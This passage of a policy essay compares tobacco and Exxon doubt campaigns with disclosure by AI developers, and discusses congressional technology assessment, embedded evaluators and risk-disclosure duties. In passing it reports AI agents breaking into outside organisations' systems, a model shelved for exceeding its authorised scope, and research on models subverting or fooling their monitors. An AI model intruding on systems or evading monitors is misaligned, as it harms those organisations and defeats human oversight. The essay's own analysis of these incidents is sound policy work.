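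Tobacco companies spoke largely through organisations they had created. They paid the Tobacco Institute more than $600 million to issue press releases, advertisements and pamphlets. The Center for Indoor Air Research published influential papers on secondhand smoke without mentioning its connection to the industry.

Some employees described the strategy frankly. In a 1969 memo, an employee of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" and called doubt the best means of competing with the facts in the public's mind. In a 1972 memo reproduced by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute wrote that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

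Regulation came slowly. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs in 1965 and banned broadcast advertising from 1971, but it did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009. Nobody can say exactly how much of this delay the campaign caused, because smoking was part of everyday life, even for doctors and legislators, and the companies also gave money to politicians.

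In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Kessler ruled that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise to defraud smokers and potential smokers. She found some of the government's allegations unproven, including the claim that the companies deliberately kept less hazardous designs off the market. The D.C. Circuit largely upheld her ruling. The companies did not begin publishing the corrective statements she had ordered until November 2017, after 11 years of appeals, according to *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022).

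### Exxon's projections

In July 1977, Exxon scientist James Black warned the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. In 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured the accuracy of the company's forecasts (*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*). In 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications, they found 16 temperature projections that company scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003, including 12 from models the scientists had built or run themselves.

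The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest, and counted it as accurate if any difference was within the statistical margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections were accurate (63 percent), rising to 12 after a correction for wrong guesses about future emissions (75 percent). The highest figure, 83 percent, comes from counting each graph or table once instead of each emissions scenario. On average the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in projections by academic and government scientists.

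Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's own models averaged 72 percent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

| Subject | What company scientists reported | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
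| Whether people are warming the planet | Every projection ruled out zero human-caused warming | 2000: science cannot confirm that fossil fuels have caused significant warming |
| When the warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainties still limit objective judgments about the human role |
| Whether models are useful | 1982: carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million means 1.3°C more warming than at 450 | 2015: the models are not good enough to tell the effects of 600 from those of 450 |

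The company made such claims through its chief executives, press releases and website. The Cato Institute, a think tank it funded, helped spread the mistaken idea that most climate scientists in the 1970s had expected global cooling. An internal memo from 1988 had recommended emphasising uncertainty about the greenhouse effect.

In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. In talking points prepared that June, the State Department said he had done so partly because of input from the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group to which ExxonMobil belonged. But the treaty also faced opposition in the Senate, which had voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

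ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions. It quoted a New York judge who in 2019 had praised its employees' diligence, but the judge was ruling on what the company had told investors about the costs of future climate rules. The company had also objected to earlier work by Supran and Oreskes because it grouped Exxon's statements with those of Mobil, a separate firm until 1999. This objection is partly valid for the 1980s and 1990s, but it does not affect the public statements in the table, which all date from after the merger. Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and they disclose this.

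Exxon published some of this science. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed publications, including the most accurate one, which scored 99 percent and which legislators could have read in 1985. But legislators could not easily learn that Exxon's managers were hearing the same thing from their own staff. Knowing this would have been useful, because a warning about oil is more convincing from an oil company than from almost anyone else.

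### Misleading people with genuine studies

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to test whether an industry can mislead policymakers without anyone lying. In the model, scientists compare an established treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is in fact slightly better. Scientists who favour the new treatment try it on patients and share their results. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment and do no research. They hear from some of the scientists and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence. A propagandist reads every study and passes on to policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

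Every study was genuine, and the scientists published all of them. Yet under many of the conditions tested, they became almost certain that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

Suppose the new treatment works 55 percent of the time, and 20 scientists each try it on ten patients. By chance, about five studies will show more failures than successes. About ten will favour the treatment, and the rest will be ties. A policymaker who follows half the scientists sees about five favourable studies and two or three unfavourable ones. The propagandist then sends her all five unfavourable studies, including some she has already read. She has now received about five results in favour and seven or eight against, so she becomes less confident in the better treatment.

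With these numbers, she would have to follow at least 16 of the 20 scientists for the evidence she sees to favor the truth on average. If she counted each study only once, nine would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that without double counting, the propagandist was weaker but still effective.

Larger studies help because fewer of them give misleading results. The new treatment would look worse than the old one in about 26 percent of ten-patient studies, 13 percent of studies with 100 patients, and fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. Adding more scientists can make things worse if policymakers still follow only a few of them, because the propagandist then has more misleading results to choose from. Journalists can have a similar effect by accident. In the model, policymakers took longer to accept the truth when journalists reported one study from each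 side for balance.

These policymakers treat the propagandist's studies like anyone else's, which is more trusting than real policymakers should be. A sensible legislator would discount studies selected by a tobacco company, which helps explain why the companies worked through organisations that seemed independent.

The model also shows that disclosure is not always enough. Policymakers go wrong even though every result is public, because they see a biased sample of the results. Adding more people who rely on that sample would not correct the mistake, just as adding voters who share the same evidence would not in Condorcet's case.

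### Who is wronged

Kessler's finding of fraud concerned people who smoked or might start. A hypothetical nurse in 1975 has never smoked, has never seen a tobacco advertisement, and accepts the Surgeon General's conclusions. The companies have not deceived her. But when she campaigns for smoke-free wards, her neighbours and her representative tell her that scientists still disagree, and she cannot persuade them even though the evidence supports her.

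Citizens can rarely check a scientific claim for themselves, so they depend on the signs Anderson listed, such as agreement among specialists and the absence of conflicts of interest. Hidden funding conceals those conflicts, and paying for dissent makes agreement harder to see. The companies damaged these means of judgement for everyone, including people who never heard their claims. Counterfeiting similarly harms people who have never handled a forged note when it makes shops suspicious of real ones.

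The nurse is entitled to take part in making the laws she lives under, which includes a fair chance to convince others. The companies took much of that chance away, so she has a complaint of her own even if secondhand smoke never makes her ill. Her case differs from that of a shopkeeper who loses trade because a swindler has cheated his customers out of their money. The shopkeeper merely suffers from a wrong done to others, since he had no right to a say in how his customers spent their money.

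### Honest dissent and manufactured doubt

Disputing evidence is also a normal part of science and politics. Industry scientists are sometimes right, and a government that could punish "doubt" might well use that power against its critics. The tobacco companies argued to the Supreme Court that fraud law should not apply to speech on matters of public concern. The Court declined to hear the case in 2010, leaving the D.C. Circuit's decision in place. According to Tobacco Control Laws, the D.C. Circuit had held that the First Amendment does not protect deliberately false or misleading statements. It had also distinguished the companies' claims from "sincere attempts to persuade".

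Reason criticises one part of that decision. The Tobacco Institute had told the public that a 1981 study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer contained a statistical error. Kessler found that the institute knew there was no such error, and that industry consultants had said the study was correct. Reason argues that this does not show that executives themselves believed secondhand smoke causes cancer, so the court should not make the companies say it does. This is a fair point about the executives' general beliefs, but the institute knew that its specific claim about the error was false. What a firm knew should therefore be judged claim by claim.

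Four questions help to separate honest dissent from manufactured doubt.

| Question | Honest dissent | Manufactured doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Does the public doubt match the private one? | The speaker is about as unsure in private | The speaker's own evidence or staff are much surer |
| What happens to unwelcome results? | The speaker reports them, or at least admits they exist | The speaker omits or suppresses them |
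| Who is speaking? | Funding and control are open | The speaker hides them |
| Could evidence change the speaker's position? | Yes, and the speaker can say what kind | No, because the position serves a fixed aim |

The first question matters most, because a company that sincerely doubts a danger and cites only favourable studies is a biased advocate, but it is not creating doubt about a danger it knows is real. The other questions are mostly useful as evidence, because outsiders can often answer them before seeing any private documents.

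The tobacco companies fail on all four counts. Exxon clearly fails on the first. It does better on the second, because its scientists published some of their projections, and on the third when it spoke in its own name.

The law should be narrower than this moral test. Courts can punish a deliberate falsehood, but a ban on selective citation would cover most campaigners, including those on the nurse's side. Requiring disclosure of funding and unpublished results is safer, because it helps people judge a doubtful claim without stopping anyone from making it. Kessler used this kind of remedy when she ordered the companies to maintain public archives of documents.

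### Rival accusations about AI companies

Frontier AI developers face accusations both that they play down dangers to avoid regulation and that they exaggerate them to look important or to get rules that suit them.

Some of the best evidence for the first accusation is a paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in 2022, which *Time* obtained and published in June 2023. OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3, one of its language models, was not in itself a high-risk system and so should be exempt from the strictest duties in the EU's planned AI law. A month before *Time* published the paper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged the US Senate to license the most powerful models. This shows that OpenAI asked for less regulation in private than in public, though not that it believed GPT-3 was dangerous, and the models Altman wanted to license were more capable than GPT-3.

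OpenAI's decision not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki is more recent evidence, but it differs from the conduct of the tobacco companies, which disputed findings that others had published.

The second accusation has many supporters. Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, told Canadian legislators that talk of existential risk was "gaslighting to take you away from the near-term risks", according to openparliament.ca. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that favoured it. Neither man had internal documents to support the charge.

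There is some circumstantial evidence for it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, which brought the company a lot of publicity. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Either caution or a desire for attention would explain the decision to withhold it. The closed cybersecurity briefings of April 2026, which may also have been sales pitches, are just as ambiguous.

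Later events make it hard to believe that developers invented these dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems. Anthropic's draft bill also fits the accusation poorly in one respect, since it would have made it harder for the government to block a model than the rival House bill would have. A company could still exaggerate how likely a catastrophe is, or how soon it might come, even if the danger is real.

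Both accusations could be true of the same company. It might stress distant dangers while playing down present ones, as Balsillie suspects, or tell investors one thing and legislators another. Proving either would require comparing what the company's staff estimated at the time with what the company said in public, as Supran and colleagues did. The company was playing the danger down if the internal estimates were higher than the public ones, and exaggerating if they were lower.

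No comparable archive of a frontier AI developer's internal risk estimates is public. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made internal emails public, but the best known concern money, control and how much research to share. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry, including safety practices and testing before release. On present evidence, neither accusation is proved to the standard of the tobacco case. This lack of proof is only weak evidence that the companies are innocent, because internal documents can take decades to come out. The tobacco industry's became public in the 1990s, some forty years after the Frank Statement, and journalists uncovered Exxon's in 2015, 38 years after Black's briefing.

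## Technology assessment offices for legislatures

Legislators could have read Exxon's best climate projection in 1985, but few of them read scientific journals. They might also miss a developer's published safety tests. Someone working for the legislature has to read such documents, question the company about them, and explain what they mean for pending bills. This work is part of technology assessment, the expert study of a technology's effects for a legislature or the public.

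If the developer with the shutdown fault discloses its 500 trials, an analyst employed by Congress might notice that all of them took place on one small simulated network and ask for results from larger ones. She could then tell members that the finding is very relevant to a bill on separate shutdown mechanisms but barely relevant to one on chatbots and children. Without her, members would probably ask the developer how much the finding matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees took expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money.

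In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than AI's developers to write rules for it, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. He concluded that regulation must be a partnership with the companies. Congress could also address its lack of expertise by hiring its own experts, as it did in the 1970s.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

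Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to give it early warning of the good and bad effects new technologies might have. Members were mainly worried about the executive branch's advantage in expertise. Representative Chuck Mosher said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the Office's policies and appointed its director. Committee chairs could request a study on their own behalf or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start a study, and so could the director after consulting the board. A small staff team worked with contractors and an advisory panel of experts and interested groups. Outside reviewers checked the draft. The reports compared policy options without recommending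 one.

From 1985 the law capped the permanent staff at 143. The budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 prices). In just over two decades the Office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* required any executive agency to supply information that the Office's staff requested. The staff could not compel private companies to do the same, but the board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and the Act does not limit that power to government. On a full board, a majority was seven of the twelve voting members, who were split evenly between the two parties, so at least one member of each party had to agree.

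Two other provisions would matter for AI. The Office could not run laboratories or test facilities, so it would have had to pay someone else to test a model. It had to give its findings to Congress but did not have to publish them, and the board could withhold anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, including trade secrets.

### The missile defence study

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The physicist Ashton Carter concluded in a 1984 background paper on space-based defenses for the Office of Technology Assessment that a perfect or nearly perfect shield was too remote a prospect to guide policy or public expectations.

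Experts from the Initiative's own office and from Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, disputed the paper's technical accuracy. The Office's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review it. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three were unsympathetic to strategic defence, and it accused the Office of political bias and of revealing sensitive information. But in the same paper, the Foundation judged the Office's quality controls to be as careful as those of other congressional agencies. Four years later, Senator Jesse Helms still called the Office's work on strategic defence "pernicious and distorted".

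Carter's main conclusion has held up, since nobody has built such a shield. But critics could easily dismiss the reviewers' verdict because Gibbons had chosen the reviewers himself. A panel picked by both parties might have been harder to dismiss. An office studying frontier AI would have the same problem whenever a finding undermined a policy one party had promised.

### Why Congress closed it

Congress ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment after Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, and the Office closed on 29 September 1995, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, said that other agencies did the same work, though he conceded that the Office had "done a good job". Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, later said that its reports had too often arrived after the decision.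 Other critics thought it served liberals, a suspicion that dated from its early association with Senator Edward Kennedy. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* observes that much of this criticism repeated objections made before the Office existed.

Duplication and cost are not very convincing explanations. Representative Henry Hyde, a Republican, supported an amendment that would have addressed both complaints by moving the work into the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money, but it did not become law. The agencies meant to take over the work also had less capacity to do it. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) reports that Congress had cut the Congressional Research Service by 29 percent since 1985 and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), by 41 percent.

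In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues instead that the Office became neutral in order to survive, because it served many committees with opposing interests and could not risk offending any of them. The Office's history fits this argument. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*, an early director, Peterson, tried to set his own broad agenda, annoyed the board, and lasted barely a year. Under his successor, Gibbons, the Office went back to answering committees' requests.

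The Office's neutrality probably also left it with few members of Congress who would fight for it. The new majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending, and closing a small agency that took no side carried little political risk. This explains better than the other accounts why praise from both parties did not save the Office, although some Republicans were also angry over missile defence.

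### Slow and expert-bound?

Full reports could take 18 months or more. Defenders of the Office point out that Congress did not have to wait for the final text, because staff also gave briefings, testimony and short memoranda during a study. That is a fair answer for most subjects, but a developer may train, test and release an AI model within 18 months, so an office assessing AI would have to rely mainly on the short memoranda.

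Richard Sclove, who wrote a report on technology assessment for the Woodrow Wilson Center, thought the Office encouraged people to believe that policy analysis can be objective, which hid the value judgments involved in choosing what to study and how. In the report, he also faulted the Office for dealing inconsistently with ethical questions and never developing a way to include laypeople's informed views.

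One former staff member called the charge that citizens had no part in the Office's studies "outrageous". Another, Fred Wood, said that participation by organised groups had been a bedrock principle, though it took time and was not always balanced. But Sclove meant ordinary citizens, not organised groups. A trade association on an advisory panel does take part in a study, but it is no substitute for the randomly chosen citizens who attended Danish consensus conferences. Sclove is right that the Office had nothing like those conferences, although a lay panel would not have helped it find out what a company was hiding.

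### European offices

European parliaments began setting up their own offices in the 1980s, partly on the American example, but they organised the work differently.

| Office | Who directs it | How it works | What it can compel from firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (1989) | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Staff interview specialists and write short, reviewed briefings | Nothing |
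| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (1990) | The Bundestag's research committee | A research institute in Karlsruhe writes long studies under contract | Nothing |
| European Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA (1987) | A panel of members | Outside researchers write most of the studies | Nothing |
| Danish Board of Technology (1986) | Its own board, with state funding until 2011 | Citizens' panels and public debates as well as expert studies | Nothing |

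The British office is the quickest of these, and the German one does the most thorough analysis. The Danish Board came closest to what Sclove wanted, but it lost its state funding and has been an independent foundation since 2012.

None of these offices needed legal powers to study genetically modified crops or mobile phone masts, because university scientists could explain much of the evidence. Frontier AI is harder for them to study because the companies hold so much of the evidence. Parliaments can compel people to provide evidence, but they give that power to committees rather than to these offices. In November 2018 a House of Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents by threatening an American software executive who had copies and was staying in London. The same committee could not make Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, come from the United States to testify.

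### What Congress has now

GAO, which audits the government for Congress, took over technology assessment in 2002 and had published 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it formed a science and technology team of 49 people, which it planned to expand to as many as 140. Its reports are normally public. GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, but it can demand a private company's records only where a law or contract gives it access. This limit showed in its April 2025 assessment of generative AI, which found that companies were generally not reporting how much energy and water their models used.

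Several groups have proposed something closer to the old Office. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final spending law left the money out. The National Academy of Public Administration, asked by Congress to study the question, recommended a congressional science adviser and a stronger GAO. One of its panel members doubted that support for a revived Office would last, since Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive it. Harvard's Ash Center, in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), proposed a successor called the Technology Assessment Service.

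After the 2026 midterms, attention moved to committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. Unlike an office of analysts, a committee could have subpoena power and write legislation, but its members would still need someone to read the documents they obtained.

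Representatives launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November, with three co-chairs and 26 founding members. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. The caucus plans to have developers, experts and officials brief members soon after a serious incident, and to connect congressional offices with outside specialists, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026).

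Speed is the caucus's main advantage over the old Office. But a caucus is an informal group with no subpoena power, so a developer can decline its invitation or attend and describe only part of what happened. In September, Don Beyer, one of the caucus's co-chairs, led a letter from ten members saying that Congress cannot rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

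### Government AI institutes

Governments have meanwhile set up their own testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test AI models before release if the developer agrees. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* urged Congress to give the American body formal legal authority.

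President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept government access to AI models voluntary. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency their models for review, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans.

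The bill would let officials see far more than any legislature's office can now. But these institutes and the NSA answer to ministers or the president, and they decide what to tell everyone else. Congress would again depend on the executive for its account of the risks, as Mosher complained in 1972. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He may well be right about weapons, but this is a reason to give some of the legislature's own analysts clearances too.

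### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators now have the best view, outside government, of what a developer knows about its risks. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun with six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

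The METR team has Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessors, but it may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly say whether it thought they were justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

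Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt. METR can publish more than a bank examiner, whose findings usually stay confidential. But the examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't choose or remove her, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

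The agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November have narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition limits the use of employees' accounts where they would be most useful, because only the engineer who has a private doubt can confirm it.

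METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge, partly because none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the terms may improve.

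Outside evaluators can find things that a company has missed. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. But outside evaluators still need the company's consent for access, so one that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

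| Body | Whom it answers to | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's technology team | Congress | Agency records, and company records mostly by consent | Its reports, except for protected details |
| House AI caucus | Nobody as a group, though each member answers to voters | What companies and officials choose to tell it | Whatever members have not promised to keep confidential |
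| UK and US AI institutes | A minister or the commerce secretary | Models and data that developers agree to share | What the government and its agreements with developers allow |
| METR at Anthropic | Its own board | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can criticise |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Its own leadership | Material agreed for each assessment | Two reports, with redactions and limits on employees' statements |
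| Transluce at OpenAI | Its own leadership | Selected models, tests and results | Its findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

### Connecting evaluators to a legislature

GAO answers to Congress but needs the companies' cooperation to see inside them. METR has that access at Anthropic, but it has no obligation to Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would make outside review compulsory. Congress would still need its own staff to read the reviews and ask what the redactions covered.

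Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment without a new founding law, because it never repealed the 1972 Act, and the board's subpoena power is still in the U.S. Code. It would have to fund the office and appoint the board's twelve members. The cost would be modest. The old Office's largest budget, unadjusted for inflation, was less than the roughly $23 million a year that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spend on federal lobbying at their latest quarterly rate. A revived office would also threaten committee chairs less than a select panel would, because it could not take over their bills.

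Such an office could receive METR's unredacted findings in confidence, publish a short account of them, and ask the board to subpoena whatever a developer refused to provide. Congress should amend the Act to lift the ban on test facilities, because an analyst may need to run a model to check a company's claim about it. It should also change the subpoena rule, which lets either party block a subpoena of a company by voting together. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force the creation of a committee of inquiry with power to take evidence. A similar rule would let three of the board's twelve members demand a developer's test results.

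## Which developer knowledge a democracy needs

Legislators who could demand a developer's records would still have to choose which ones to request, because a frontier AI developer holds a huge number of documents and most have nothing to do with any public decision. The five steps of the democratic argument imply a test for identifying those that do.

### Deriving the test

Under step 2, a community really makes a decision only if it can obtain the knowledge that bears on it, so its claim covers only knowledge that matters to a decision. Under step 3, the developer has knowledge that others cannot count on getting, so the claim excludes whatever outsiders can reliably find out for themselves. Steps 1 and 5 supply a limit. The community is entitled to the knowledge because it is entitled to control a danger to all its members, and a disclosure that spread the danger would reduce that control.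 A developer therefore owes the public a piece of risk knowledge if

1. a live public decision turns on it,
2. the public cannot count on getting it any other way, and
3. the developer can give it in a form that does not itself spread the hazard.

A decision depends on a piece of knowledge if someone could reasonably choose differently because of it. Suppose a legislator thinks a two-month delay is justified only if the chance of an accident is above 1 percent. A safety test whose possible results all fall between 0.2 and 0.6 percent would not affect her vote. But a colleague who thinks the same accident would be two and a half times as bad would support the delay at any chance above 0.4 percent, so the result could change his vote. Because citizens may reasonably disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, the first condition has to cover knowledge that would matter on any reasonable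 view, not only the developer's.

Whether a democracy needs a developer's test result also depends on what the test could have found, not on what it did find. Developers therefore have a duty to disclose reassuring results as well as alarming ones. If they published only the alarming ones, voters would overestimate the danger.

A decision is "live" if officials or legislators could make it now and the knowledge would give them a reason to consider it, so the choice to leave developers alone is always live. A bill need not already be pending, because legislators can't introduce one about a shutdown fault they haven't heard of.

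A developer that applied this test to each document would be judging its own case. A legislature can avoid this by applying the test in advance to categories of knowledge and letting an independent reviewer decide on exceptions. The drawback is that developers will have to file some reports that turn out to be useless.

Step 5 excuses a developer from unreasonable burdens, so a genuine trade secret can be a reason to give less detail or to tell fewer people, just as a hazard can.

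### Capabilities, incidents and near misses

The results of dangerous-capability tests meet all three conditions. Whether to license a model, delay it or pay for better defences depends on what the model can do, and before release only the developer and the people it invites can test that. After release, outsiders can test the public version but usually not the version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them. A developer can report what it tested, how hard it tried to elicit harmful behaviour and how well the model did, without revealing the prompts that worked.

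The knowledge a democracy needs also includes records of incidents and near misses. Legislators deciding whether to rely on voluntary safeguards need to know how often those safeguards fail, and often only the developer has that information.

### Models the public never sees

Developers increasingly use their most capable models for their own research, sometimes long before release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could put weaknesses into the company's code or corrupt the training data of later models. Rules that apply only at release would come too late to prevent this. To decide whether rules should apply earlier, a legislature needs to know what the models do inside the company.

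Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose information about their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a company would report what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and whether it has tested if a model can fool its monitors. The public would get broad summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details.

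The answers would also indicate how much of a firm's own research AI already does. This affects how soon a legislature has to act, because if models speed up the development of better models, a law that takes two years to pass may arrive several model generations late.

A developer that reveals a large shift of computing power to internal use may prompt its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised or high-level figures. This protects trade secrets better than it prevents a race, since even a rough figure could alarm rivals if it rose quickly. But secrecy can also encourage a race, because rivals may assume the worst. Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers benefit when outsiders find worrying uses early. That seems too hopeful, because the company bears the embarrassment while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

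A company may also decide never to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' account of a Wall Street Journal report. Shelving it protected customers from that version, but the public still has a claim to know what went wrong. Rivals may be building similar models, OpenAI's next model may have the same fault, and a company can keep using a shelved model internally.

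A law that required reports only on shelved models would give developers a reason to call every cancellation a postponement, or even to release a model they had doubts about. A better law would require a report within a fixed time after training ends, whatever the company then does with the model.

### Accepted risk, dissent, forecasts and spending

Every developer that releases a dangerous model accepts some chance of catastrophe on everyone's behalf. Citizens can't judge whether that chance is acceptable without knowing roughly how large it is and why the developer accepted it, and no attacker could use the figure. This information is therefore among the clearest examples of what a developer owes the public.

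Many developers may not have a figure for how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve safety frameworks they assessed scored below 25 percent on defining this tolerance. The frameworks often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company without an explicit limit still sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are enough, but outsiders cannot examine that limit or notice when the company loosens it. If a developer has not worked out a figure, a duty to disclose can at least make it admit that, which would be worth knowing.

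Knowing about dissent inside a developer helps a legislature decide how far to trust the developer's own assessment, and therefore whether to pay for an independent check. The dissenters' names would not affect that decision, so the public has no claim to them.

Some developer forecasts are more useful to a democracy than others. An executive's opinion about when AI will surpass people adds little to the many forecasts already available. But outsiders cannot reproduce a forecast based on unpublished test results and planned training runs, and such a forecast could show a legislature how long it has to prepare. The developer could publish a range of dates and share the plans behind it with officials.

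The case for disclosing safety spending is the weakest of these. The figure measures effort rather than safety, and a company can raise it by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work. Legislators would need it if they were considering a spending minimum, or if a developer cited its safety budget to argue against regulation. Even then, the share of staff and computing power that goes to safety would probably be more informative than a sum of money.

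### What the public has no claim to

Model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, fail the test. Anyone who had them could run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take them back. Reading billions of numbers would also not help a legislator make decisions. Under the test, developers may still publish their weights, as some do, but the public has no democratic claim to demand it.

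Working attack instructions fail for the same reason, although the public may still need to know that a model can produce them. Product plans and most source code fail because no public decision depends on them. An independent evaluator may need to use the weights to check a developer's claims, but this requires only controlled access, not publication.

### What the laws require

Three US states have frontier AI laws that follow much the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California came first with SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York later amended its law to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

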